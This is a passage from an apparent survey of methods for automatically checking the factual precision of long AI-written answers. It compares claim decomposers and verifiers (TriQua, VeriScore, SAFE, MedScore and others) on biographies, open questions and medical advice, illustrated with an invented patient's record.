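The French example has four units. If only the year is wrong, TriQua gives 3/4 and VeriScore gives 1/2. The program counts repeated units once. For example, it may attach "played for Corinthians" to each of two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won there, but it counts that unit only once.

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on the 157 ChatGPT biographies from the 2023 human study, using each of five open models in turn for the splitting and checking. The table shows the range across the five models. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a biography's automatic and human scores.

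| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89 to 0.91 | 7.9 to 8.5 |
| VeriScore | 0.88 to 0.89 | 8.7 to 9.0 |
| RefChecker | 0.86 to 0.90 | 8.5 to 10.1 |

TriQua had the smallest error with every model, but its advantage over VeriScore was always less than one point. When Liu and colleagues scored each fact as a whole, without partial credit, TriQua's error rose by one to two points. The human scores may favour TriQua, because annotators calculated them from lists of short facts and TriQua also counts small units.

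Partial credit doesn't resolve the metformin case. The base statement would be that she takes metformin, which is false, and the dose would be a qualifier. The verifier has to decide whether a correct dose of a drug she no longer takes is an error. It must report every part that fails, but its instructions don't cover a qualifier whose base statement is false. The response could therefore still score either 20% or 40%.

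Liu and colleagues also had two AI models judge the claims themselves on LongFact, a set of long answers on subjects such as business and virology. The larger Qwen model judged 98.5% of TriQua's claims faithful to the text, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker. VeriScore's claims were more often self-contained (98.0% against TriQua's 95.4%), but sometimes only because VeriScore had added information that was not in the text. Liu and colleagues told the judges to accept claims that dropped a date or place if the core statement stayed the same. That is reasonable for a footballer's career but risky for a prescription, where the date can decide whether the claim is true.

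### Different decomposers, different scores

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the choice of decomposer matters. They took the biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study, split them into claims in several ways, and used the same verifier throughout. To compare the decomposers, they introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support. The verifier checks each claim against the sentence it came from, instead of against Wikipedia as in FActScore.

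Their own decomposer draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that the simplest facts are properties of individuals or relations between them. They split 21 example sentences by hand on this principle and put some in the prompt. The other decomposers use prompts from earlier studies or a parser. All figures in the table are averages over the 12 models.

| Decomposer | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
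|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Language model given a parsed sentence | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| Prompt from the WiCE study | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Parser, with a language model to fix the grammar | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |

Finer splitting did not consistently raise or lower the score. The Russell-style decomposer produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet the two gave the same average score. Splitting errors affected the score much more. The original sentences supported only 86% of the parser's claims, which included "Rights are civil" (from a mention of civil rights) and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The parser's average score was 11 points below that of the FActScore prompt. It also scored ChatGPT slightly above GPT-4,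 whereas every other decomposer scored GPT-4 about three or four points higher.

DecompScore is higher for longer lists of faithful claims, so a decomposer could raise it by stating each fact twice. It also has no known maximum, because there is no agreed point at which to stop splitting. For instance, the decomposers could have divided the date of Alfred Hitchcock's death into day, month and year, but none did. The check behind DecompScore, whether the original sentence supports each claim, may be more useful than the score. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting every claim that fails it, so that claims the decomposer invented don't count against the model under test. With the FActScore prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. Part of that rise may come from replies in which a model declined to write a biography, which the researchers had not removed.

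Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, classified the mistakes that decomposers make. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, these include omitted context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning. Omitting even one word can cause a serious error. Suppose the decomposer shortens a sentence about the invented patient from "She has no family history of heart disease" to "She has no family history of disease". Her mother's breast cancer contradicts the shortened version, so the verifier would correctly reject a claim that was not in the response.

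Newer decomposers may make fewer serious mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 split passages. The reviewers found problems in 11 of them, mostly slight shifts in meaning or incomplete splitting, but no invented or missing claims. When they corrected the faulty lists and ran the check again, the scores of those 11 passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

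### Training a decomposer to suit the verifier

Verifiers differ in the size of claim they handle best, so some researchers train the decomposer with feedback from the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes DyDecomp, which learns when to split a claim further and is rewarded when the verifier becomes more confident. But a confident verifier can still be wrong. When Magomere and colleagues tested DyDecomp, it produced only 1.66 claims per input on average. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the verifier using DyDecomp's claims recognised 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

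Magomere and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. It first learned from examples that a much larger Llama model had written. It then practised by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, has three equal parts. One is for correct formatting, and another is for meeting a checklist of claim quality, as judged by a third model. The last part depends on the verifier:

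reward = 1 − (*p* − *l*)²

Here *l* is 1 if people judged the original sentence to be supported and 0 if they did not. The verifier gives each claim a probability of being supported, and *p* is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one doubtful claim can lower it sharply. The decomposer's reward is therefore highest when its claims lead the verifier to a confident and correct verdict on the sentence.

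When trained without the examples and the checklist, the model split text less and did better on biographies like those in its training data. But it did worse than the untrained model on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions. Training with both avoided most of that loss.

The results are macro-F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. The trained decomposer averaged 71.8 over six tests, against 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt, 65.9 for DyDecomp and 65.5 for FActScore's prompt. A Llama model about fifty times larger scored 71.1 with the same instructions but no training. The gains over the better alternatives are modest and come mostly from biographies. On the Copilot answers, the trained decomposer's balanced accuracy was 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison also doesn't test checking the text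 without splitting it.

### The case against splitting

Hu and colleagues note that splitting text into separate facts improved fact-checking in some studies and made it worse in others. The argument against splitting is that it introduces errors, that strong verifiers can judge whole sentences, and that checking short claims directly works at least as well.

There is good evidence that splitting introduces errors. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that after one bad split, the final verdict can be wrong even if the verifier judges every claim correctly. Combining the verdicts adds another risk, because a sentence usually passes only if all its claims do. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, it will reject about 19% of fully supported sentences with four claims, assuming its errors are independent.

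Strong verifiers seem to gain little from having a sentence split into atomic facts. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of models that check text against documents, compared checking whole claims with checking their atomic facts. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised verifiers, but cost two to four times as much. *MiniCheck* advises against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

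Studies of claims about numbers suggest the same. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting such claims improved the results considerably. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which had a language model reason through each claim several times, adding sub-questions made the results worse. Some sub-questions led the model away from the main point to side issues, and the repeated attempts already covered different aspects of the claim. The two studies used different systems, so better verifiers are only one possible explanation for the different results.

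The best evidence on short claims comes from the paper that introduced TriQua. It used CLEARFACTS, a set of about 1,600 claims that come with evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to search. Direct checking had the highest overall macro-F1 with all five models, at 83.7 to 87.6, compared with 81.9 to 85.9 for TriQua. The gap was 0.3 points with the largest Qwen model and 1.9 to 4.1 points with the other four. TriQua scored lower mainly because it rejected claims that the dataset labels as supported.

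Liu and colleagues examined 50 of those rejections and blamed the splitting for only four. They found that the verifier had been too strict in 20 cases and that the original claim was flawed in 23, for example because it overstated the evidence. TriQua may therefore have been right in almost half of the cases that counted against it. However, Liu and colleagues were judging their own system, and they looked only at cases where direct checking had agreed with the label, so the sample can't show how often direct checking was wrong.

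The test also leaves out one of the main reasons for splitting a sentence, which is to find better evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score on a set of social-media rumours by about six points when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When every claim came with the original sentence's evidence, the benefit almost disappeared on that set, and splitting lowered the score by almost seven points on another. Splitting is therefore more likely to help if the program also searches separately for each claim.

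Even if all three premises hold, they concern a task with one right label per sentence, which gives no credit for showing which part of a mixed sentence is wrong. For the sentence about the invented patient's diabetes and metformin, "not supported" would be the correct label, but a doctor couldn't tell from it whether to question the diagnosis or the drug.

A strong verifier could identify the faulty part of a sentence without a separate decomposer, as TriQua's does within a single fact. That would be enough to correct the text, but calculating factual precision also requires counting the correct claims. One compromise would be to split every sentence into claims for the count, check each sentence as a whole, and check individual claims only in the sentences that fail. This would save most of the checking in a largely accurate response, but if the verifier missed an error in a sentence, all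 of that sentence's claims would count as supported.

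## What "supported" means

Once the decomposer has listed the claims, the verifier decides which of them the source supports. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test. The source supports a claim if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to [the source], [the claim]."

Their example is a Wikipedia passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The passage doesn't give his age, but a reader would accept "According to this passage, George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Whether a claim passes the test also depends on when it is made. "According to her record, she takes metformin" was a fair statement about the invented patient on 2 May but not on 10 May, a week after she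 stopped.

The definition doesn't specify how confident a verifier must be to call a claim supported, so two verifiers can apply it correctly and still disagree about a borderline claim.

### Truth, plausibility and citations

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues confirmed through Google Books that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, but Wikipedia didn't mention it, so the claim was true but unsupported. If a nurse had entered another patient's penicillin rash in the invented patient's record, the record would support the false claim that she had the rash. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

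A claim can copy the source's words and still be unsupported. PerplexityAI repeated a journalist's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman as fact. Wikipedia quotes the praise, so it supports the claim that the journalist wrote it, but not the praise itself.

A plausible claim is easy to accept without evidence. "She takes metformin" would sound right for almost anyone with the patient's diagnosis, and only her record shows that she has stopped taking it.

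A cited page may not support the claim it is cited for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes AI judges that score a cited page separately for relevance and for factual support. The instructions for scoring relevance also included whether the page provided supporting information. This overlap was the most common reason judges disagreed about relevance, and they did so over pages that were on the right topic but had the wrong facts.

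### Contradicted or not mentioned

A claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it, or if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The invented patient's record contradicts "She has no drug allergies" but does neither for "She has no family history of heart disease". A score that combines the two verdicts treats both claims as equal errors, even though a doctor who believed the first might prescribe penicillin, to which the patient is allergic.

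Merging contradicted and unsettled claims into one label can also hide a model's error rate. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and had too little information to settle the other 30.5%. With a merged label, nearly a third of the claims would be "not supported". If the score left out the unsettled claims, about 98% of the rest would count as correct. The actual error rate could be from about 1% to 32%, because an unsettled claim may be true but obscure, or made up.

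Min and colleagues' merged label hides other problems too. They took 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" facts and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence contradicts a word, date or number | 10 (33.3%) | "Pitcher of the Year" instead of "Pitcher of the Week" |
| A sentence contradicts the claim in another way | 3 (10.0%) | A "successful" film that was a commercial failure |
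| The error shows only after reading the whole page | 7 (23.3%) | A film role that Wikipedia doesn't list |
| The claim is subjective | 5 (16.7%) | The praise for Boseman |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 (3.3%) | A remark that little is known about the person |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 (3.3%) | One award in a table, "various" awards in the text |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 (10.0%) | A job that only the employer's page mentions |

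Wikipedia had a single sentence contradicting the fact in only 13 of the 30 cases. The sample is small and comes from one system, but it shows that "not supported" claims need further checking before anyone corrects them.

### Claims that need an inference

Min and colleagues also examined cases where two annotators gave the same fact different labels. Only 21% were mistakes. Different interpretations of the fact and subjective claims each accounted for another 21%. In 16% the fact was very likely but not stated, and in 11% the label depended on how strict the annotator was. The remaining cases involved inconsistencies in Wikipedia (5%) or two people with similar names (5%). These percentages would fit a sample of just 19 cases, so the exact shares mean little.

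One disputed claim was that the cricketer Jack Leach made his Test debut in March 2018. The Wikipedia passage says that he joined England's squad on 16 March and made his debut in the second match, but does not date that match. A lenient annotator would accept the claim, but a strict one would want the date.

Other inferences need knowledge from outside the source. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that at least 159 of 1,749 test examples (9.1%) were ambiguous, even after a model had filtered out statements that were unclear in themselves. They removed these examples to create CLEARFACTS, on which Liu and colleagues tested TriQua. In 20% of the ambiguous cases, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, for example that "Red Devils" is a name for Manchester United. Other causes were incomplete or indirect documents (38%), wording with several meanings (30%)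 and numerical precision (10%).

Judging the patient's allergy claim also requires outside knowledge. Not every rash after a drug is an allergic reaction, so a strict verifier might label "She has no drug allergies" as not mentioned instead of contradicted. Factual precision would stay the same, but the doctor would lose a warning. If the response had claimed that she is allergic to penicillin, the claim would count as supported only if the verifier inferred an allergy from the rash, so the score would depend on that inference. Clinicians also disagree about which of the three labels fits a claim.

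AI verifiers can be stricter than the people who labelled the test data. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on claims whose evidence was easy to find. Given a passage that calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction, the model did not reject the claim that it is a horror film. This was an error according to the test labels, but a film can be both. The model also failed to check a percentage by dividing two numbers in the evidence, which is harder to defend. A project that uses such a verifier should decide in advance which inferences to allow.

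### Claims that are partly right

The atomic-fact method handles partly correct claims mainly by splitting them, but decomposers sometimes leave two statements together. Suppose that "She has no drug allergies and no family history of heart disease" reaches the verifier as one claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs the verifier to answer "refute" if the evidence contradicts something in the claim, and "not enough evidence" if part of the claim can't be verified. If the patient's record lists a drug allergy but doesn't mention family history, both rules apply, and the instructions don't determine the verdict.

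A claim can be partly right even when it contains only one fact. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking peer reviews against the papers they discuss, gives the example of a reviewer who says a method outperforms all its competitors when the paper shows that it outperforms most of them. *Peerify* labels this claim "partially supported", and *CoVer* (2026) uses the same label for claims that mix supported and unsupported parts. FActScore would give the reviewer's claim no credit. The extra label is more informative, but someone has to decide how much a partially supported claim adds to the score.

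### When missing information counts as evidence

One of the seven errors that took reading a whole page to find was the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film, and the film's page doesn't mention her. No sentence contradicts the claim, but one of the pages would probably have mentioned the role if she had played it.

Byoungjae Min, Edemacu and colleagues state the general rule in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026). A missing fact justifies the answer "no" only if the scope of the question, *S(q)*, lies within the scope that the evidence covers completely, *S(E)*. For example, a complete list of papers from a conference's main track can't show that no paper in any track had a certain title.

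By this rule, another of the seven errors looks doubtful. PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, and the annotators found no mention of this on his Wikipedia page. Wikipedia isn't meant to list everyone's donations, so "not mentioned" would be a fairer label than "contradicted".

Under this rule, the patient's record doesn't support the claim about heart disease, because nothing in it indicates that anyone asked about conditions in her family other than her mother's breast cancer. If the record included a completed questionnaire about heart disease and cancer in all her close relatives, with only the mother's cancer ticked, the missing tick for heart disease would support the claim. The entry "no chest pain" states the negative directly, so it needs no such reasoning.

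Language models often apply the rule badly. *When Absence Is Evidence* reports a test with 2,500 pairs of examples that had the same question and the same facts within each pair, but only one source complete enough to justify "no". Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of the cases where the source didn't justify it, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 28%, 12% and 25%. But when only the type of source implied that it was incomplete, none of the models recognised this in more than 28% of cases, with or without the explanation. These are fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. Medical notes rarely list what nobody asked about, so a verifier for patient records would often face this kind of case.

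### Conflicting and missing evidence

FActScore's definition assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, but Wikipedia sometimes does. It gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See. A verifier that retrieves only one of the two passages will give a confident verdict on either date. *ElementCheck* places such conflicts under "not enough evidence", while Pavlíček and colleagues allow a separate verdict of "conflicting evidence". The separate verdict is more useful for patient records because it would alert a doctor that the record itself may need correcting.

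A verifier can also miss evidence that the source does contain. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) separates two meanings of "absent": the search returned nothing relevant, or the whole accessible record contains nothing relevant. Only the second justifies concluding that the source doesn't mention a claim. The difference matters in FActScore, where Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with retrieval. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, other passages distracted the model from the right one. In one case (3%), the model misjudged the right passage without being distracted. Better retrieval would not fix every case where direct evidence was missing, because five passages can't show that a fact is missing from an entire page.

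Searching more text can cause the opposite error. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their verifier small collections of about 50 Wikipedia passages, then all of Wikipedia, about 20.8 million passages. The number of correct verdicts stayed at 101 out of 128 for claims that had evidence, but fell from 49 to 14 out of 65 for claims labelled "not enough information". Nearly all the errors on the latter were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those verdicts may be right, if Wikipedia contains evidence that the annotators missed. In other cases, the model probably treated a related passage as proof.

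### How two kinds of verifier decide

Min and colleagues' True/False verifier is a general language model. It can't answer "not mentioned", although a different prompt could add that option. Its broad knowledge helps with inferences such as the one from a rash to an allergy, but can also lead it to accept a plausible claim that the passages don't support.

A general model's verdict can conflict with its own reasoning. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a model on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". Eight of the ten models the researchers compared sometimes gave verdicts that conflicted with their own assessments of the passages.

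HallDetect, the detector that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, uses a general model only to list the claims. A much smaller entailment model, with 435 million parameters, then checks each claim against passages of five different lengths. The program keeps the claim's highest entailment probability and its highest contradiction probability, which may come from different passages:

claim score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

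Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with made-up probabilities and a short news article about a transit plan. In the article, the mayor speaks in favour of the plan. The article does not mention parking.

| Claim | Entailment | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the line | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
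| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

HallDetect caught at least 96% of unfaithful news summaries, compared with 52% when the same entailment model was given the whole article and summary at once. But only 58% to 64% of the summaries HallDetect flagged were unfaithful.

HallDetect has trouble with claims that the source doesn't mention. Both of their probabilities tend to be low, so the score is close to zero, and a tiny change in either probability can make it positive or negative. If any claim scores zero or less, the program flags the whole response. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the claim scores and flags the response if the mean is 0.5 or lower. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 and a tenth, "She has no family history of heart disease", isn't mentioned in the source and scores 0.05. The mean is about 0.67, so the response passes. If the tenth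 claim had scored −0.05, the whole response would have been flagged.

Conflicting evidence also produces a score near zero, because a strong entailment probability cancels a strong contradiction probability. A reviewer can tell the two situations apart only by looking at the separate probabilities and the passages that produced them.

HallDetect doesn't depend on a search to select the right passages. But its shortest passages are each one-sixteenth of the source, so even these would be about 1,000 words long in a 16,000-word patient record. The program cuts off text beyond the entailment model's input limit and loses any evidence there. It also checks at most ten claims per response.

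Small verifiers are also weaker at inferences with several steps. Seo and colleagues compared a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's o1, given a few worked examples. The checker's macro-F1 score was close to o1's on scientific claims (89.8 against 93.2) but much lower on CoverBench, which requires complex reasoning (59.3 against 75.1).

A small verifier's training data affects whether it can recognise insufficient evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained an entailment model on examples in which "not enough information" always came with a placeholder instead of real evidence. The model learned to recognise the placeholder perfectly, but when they gave it 54 claims with related but insufficient text, it judged every one supported or refuted. Training on related but insufficient passages raised the share it got right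 to 69%. A developer choosing a small verifier for patient records should therefore test it on pairs such as the heart-disease claim and the mother's breast cancer, where the source covers the right topic but doesn't settle the claim.

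## Beyond biographies: open questions and medical advice

Answers to open questions are more varied than biographies. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer that compares betacyanin, the pigment that makes beetroot red, to a superhero's cape. A decomposer that lists every statement will list this figure of speech as a fact, and the answer will lose credit because no source can support it. Opinions, anecdotes, advice and hypothetical cases cause the same problem.

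An answer to an open question also has no obvious source to check it against. A reply about how medieval castles were furnished may mention a dozen buildings, each with its own page, so the checker has to look for evidence claim by claim.

### SAFE: a web search for every claim

To address the problem of the source, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of prompts called LongFact and a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. GPT-4 wrote LongFact's 2,280 prompts, which cover 38 topics, including chemistry, the arts and historical events. Some ask about objects, such as a person or place, and others about broad concepts. When testing a model, the team added a request for as many details and examples as possible.

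SAFE has five steps:

1. A language model splits the response into claims, using the FActScore prompt with a short description of the task added.
2. The model rewrites each claim to be self-contained. FActScore can leave "his film credits" as it is because its verifier reads only one person's page, but a web search needs the name.
3. The model decides whether each claim is relevant to the question and drops those that are not. Wei and colleagues' example is a remark about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower.
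4. The program runs five Google searches for each remaining claim.
5. The model judges whether the search results support the claim.

The original version used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the language model, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of invented content in model answers.

SAFE's developers compared its ratings with human labels on about 16,000 facts. The two agreed on 72% of them, VentureBeat reported, and in a sample of 100 disagreements SAFE was right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE disagreed with the annotators and was wrong on about 7% of all the facts. Any mistakes it shared with the annotators would make its total error rate higher.

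Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. A more serious problem is that SAFE searched the whole web, whereas the human labels came from Min and colleagues' biography study, which allowed only Wikipedia. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore come from true statements that Wikipedia omits, not from better judgement. The comparison also covered only biographies, as Song and colleagues point out, although SAFE was meant for 38 topics.

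A later study, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), removed the difference in sources by having annotators with full internet access label 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with them less often than BAFE, a simpler checker that consults Wikipedia first and runs at most one Google search per fact. The researchers built BAFE themselves, but they plausibly attribute the gap to Google's short snippets, which often lack context, and to SAFE's five searches, which often found the same pages.

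There is better support for the general idea that a model with search tools can outdo ordinary annotators. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), an AI judge with such tools chose correctly between pairs of LongFact answers more often than human annotators did, perhaps because people get tired or run out of time. AI judges are also sensitive to how they are set up. In the same experiments, changing only the prompt and the way the program read the reply raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge without tools from 63% to 78%.

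Search results also change over time, which makes a SAFE score hard to reproduce. For this reason *IUQ* (2026), a study of how to measure a model's uncertainty, used only 50 LongFact prompts whose subjects have their own Wikipedia entries, and checked the answers against those entries. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual, replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. That test covered only questions about objects, which are the most likely to have a Wikipedia page.

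### VeriScore: listing only what can be checked

Song and colleagues' own metric, VeriScore, keeps the web search but extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays one claim because the year and place belong to the same event. A single extraction step replaces the first three steps of SAFE. The decomposer reads one marked sentence at a time, along with the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence. It returns self-contained claims, or none if the sentence contains only advice, opinion or fiction.

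The extractor does seem to distinguish fiction from factual writing. It took about two claims per sentence from biographies written by GPT-4, but only three per hundred sentences from short stories by the same model.

Song and colleagues also examined SAFE's relevance filter. They ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, which produced 211 claims, and the filter removed 11% of them. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant and should have been kept. The rest were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all, and the decomposer should not have listed them. The texts contained no off-topic remarks like the one about the Nile, so the filter had none to remove.

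This is a small sample, and relevance is partly a matter of opinion. One removed claim gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace, in an answer to a question about how castles looked inside. Song and colleagues count it as relevant because the answer offers the castle as an example, but another reader might agree with SAFE that it is irrelevant.

They then asked three annotators to compare the two methods' claim lists for 120 texts of eight kinds. The annotators preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements (93%), and also favoured it for biographies. They complained that SAFE listed trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and that it split one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims. The result probably overstates VeriScore's lead. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance filter, which might have removed some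 of the trivial claims. They also told the annotators to prefer lists with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce.

Even after unverifiable material is left out, the remaining claims can be hard to check. Claims from answers to everyday "explain it to me" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biography claims, and many are hard to split further. One such claim is that winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

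VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and gives the verifier up to ten results. People used these results to judge 320 claims and found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. For 40%, the results did not address some part of the claim, and for the remaining 2.2% they conflicted with each other. Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the unsettled claims. Two were too vague to check, and the full text of a page confirmed one. More searching on the other 12 found weak evidence against one and nothing conclusive on the rest. Outside biographies, then, "not supported" usually means that the evidence found does not settle the claim. VeriScore nevertheless gives contradicted and unsettled claims the same label, as FActScore does.

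Song and colleagues used VeriScore to grade 16 models on six kinds of prompt. Its final score, F1@K, also rewards a response for making enough supported claims. LongFact, one of the six, was already a fairly easy test in 2024. Every model scored higher on it than on any of the other five. Gemma 2B, a very small model, scored 60.7 out of 100 on LongFact and 4.6 on biographies, while GPT-4o scored 86.7 and 56.7.

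### Advice with conditions: MedScore

Medical answers to patients contain much of what VeriScore leaves out, including recommendations, reassurance and instructions. Much of their useful content also depends on a condition. Suppose a chatbot tells the invented patient, "If your kidneys are healthy, metformin is safe for you." Splitting this into short facts gives "Your kidneys are healthy", which the chatbot never said, and "Metformin is safe for you", which leaves out the condition.

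*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) found that the FActScore prompt can drop conditions when it splits medical advice into separate claims. One sentence in the paper's data said that a doctor might suggest a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. The decomposer turned it into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and an unconditional recommendation to see a specialist. Instructions such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" are also hard to compare with a textbook, because textbooks describe what a drug does rather than telling the reader to take it.

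They list six ways a claim can be invalid. It can be unverifiable, invented, incomplete, badly structured, dependent on missing context, or redundant. A seventh fault, omission, applies to the whole list of claims. Their examples of unverifiable claims include "you are experiencing pain" and "I spoke with your doctor", because no medical reference work could confirm them. A patient's record might confirm them, so whether a claim can be checked depends partly on the source.

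MedScore's decomposer is a prompt for GPT-4o mini that contains warnings against each of these faults and eight worked examples. It turns advice into statements and keeps any conditions attached to it. Huang and colleagues compared it with the FActScore and VeriScore decomposers on 300 answers to questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. To produce the answers, they had a large Llama model add explanations and sympathetic remarks to each doctor's reply without changing the advice.

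FActScore's prompt produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore's 13.6 and VeriScore's 3.9. VeriScore extracted no claims from 15% of the answers, although almost all the answers should contain some medical information. Two annotators inspected all the claims from three answers and judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. MedScore produced about three times as many valid claims as VeriScore, but three answers are a very small sample.

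Huang and colleagues scored the answers with every combination of the three decomposers and four ways of checking. In two of these, GPT-4o and the medical model OpenBioLLM checked the claims using only what they had learned in training. In the other two, Mistral Small compared the claims with either the doctor's original reply or passages from medical papers and textbooks.

| Decomposer | GPT-4o, from memory | OpenBioLLM, from memory | Doctor's reply | Medical literature |
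|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

The same answers score from 32% to 95%, depending on how they are split into claims, which model verifies the claims, and which source the claims are checked against. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenBioLLM as the verifier raises the score by 52 points when the claims come from FActScore. Replacing FActScore's claims with VeriScore's raises it by 50 points when GPT-4o is the verifier. Changing the source from the doctor's reply to the literature lowers it by 30 points when MedScore's claims are verified by Mistral Small.

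Most of these differences have little to do with the quality of the advice. The answers follow doctors' replies closely, so 32% is implausibly low. GPT-4o rejected many of FActScore's invalid claims, which lowered the score, while OpenBioLLM accepted most of them. The search of the literature often found no relevant passage for a true claim. Huang and colleagues had removed Wikipedia from that collection because the search sometimes returned the plots of medical dramas. The column for the doctor's reply measures whether the Llama model stayed faithful to that reply. VeriScore's averages leave out answers for which it listed no claims. Huang and colleagues advise against relying on any single score.

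They also tried the decomposers on PUMA, a collection of answers by ordinary people on Yahoo! Answers. VeriScore returned no claims for 54% of these, and MedScore for 10%, some of which had nothing to check. In one answer, to a question about losing weight quickly, the writer suggests starvation and mentions laxatives, then adds that they don't recommend this. MedScore's claims include that starving oneself is not healthy and that quick weight loss is not healthy. A verifier should accept both, so an answer that suggests a dangerous method could get a high score. Turning advice into statements makes it checkable, but the statements may no longer show what the writer told the reader to do.

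### Rewriting the facts that fail

A claim list can also be used to correct an answer before anyone reads it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system that does this for questions about cancer treatment. Its source is a collection of clinical guidelines, cut into overlapping passages of 512 tokens. GPT-4o carries out all five steps:

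1. It answers the question with the help of the seven most relevant passages.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. It labels each fact true or false, using seven newly retrieved passages. It also consults the question, so that details about the patient don't fail merely because no guideline mentions them.
4. It rewrites each false fact and checks the new version, for up to three rounds.
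5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected facts.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts every fact, so it can't repair an error that the verifier misses. Vladika and colleagues therefore cared more about catching false facts than about avoiding false alarms. Adding four worked examples to the prompts raised the share of false facts caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered the share of flagged facts that were actually false from 95% to 61%.

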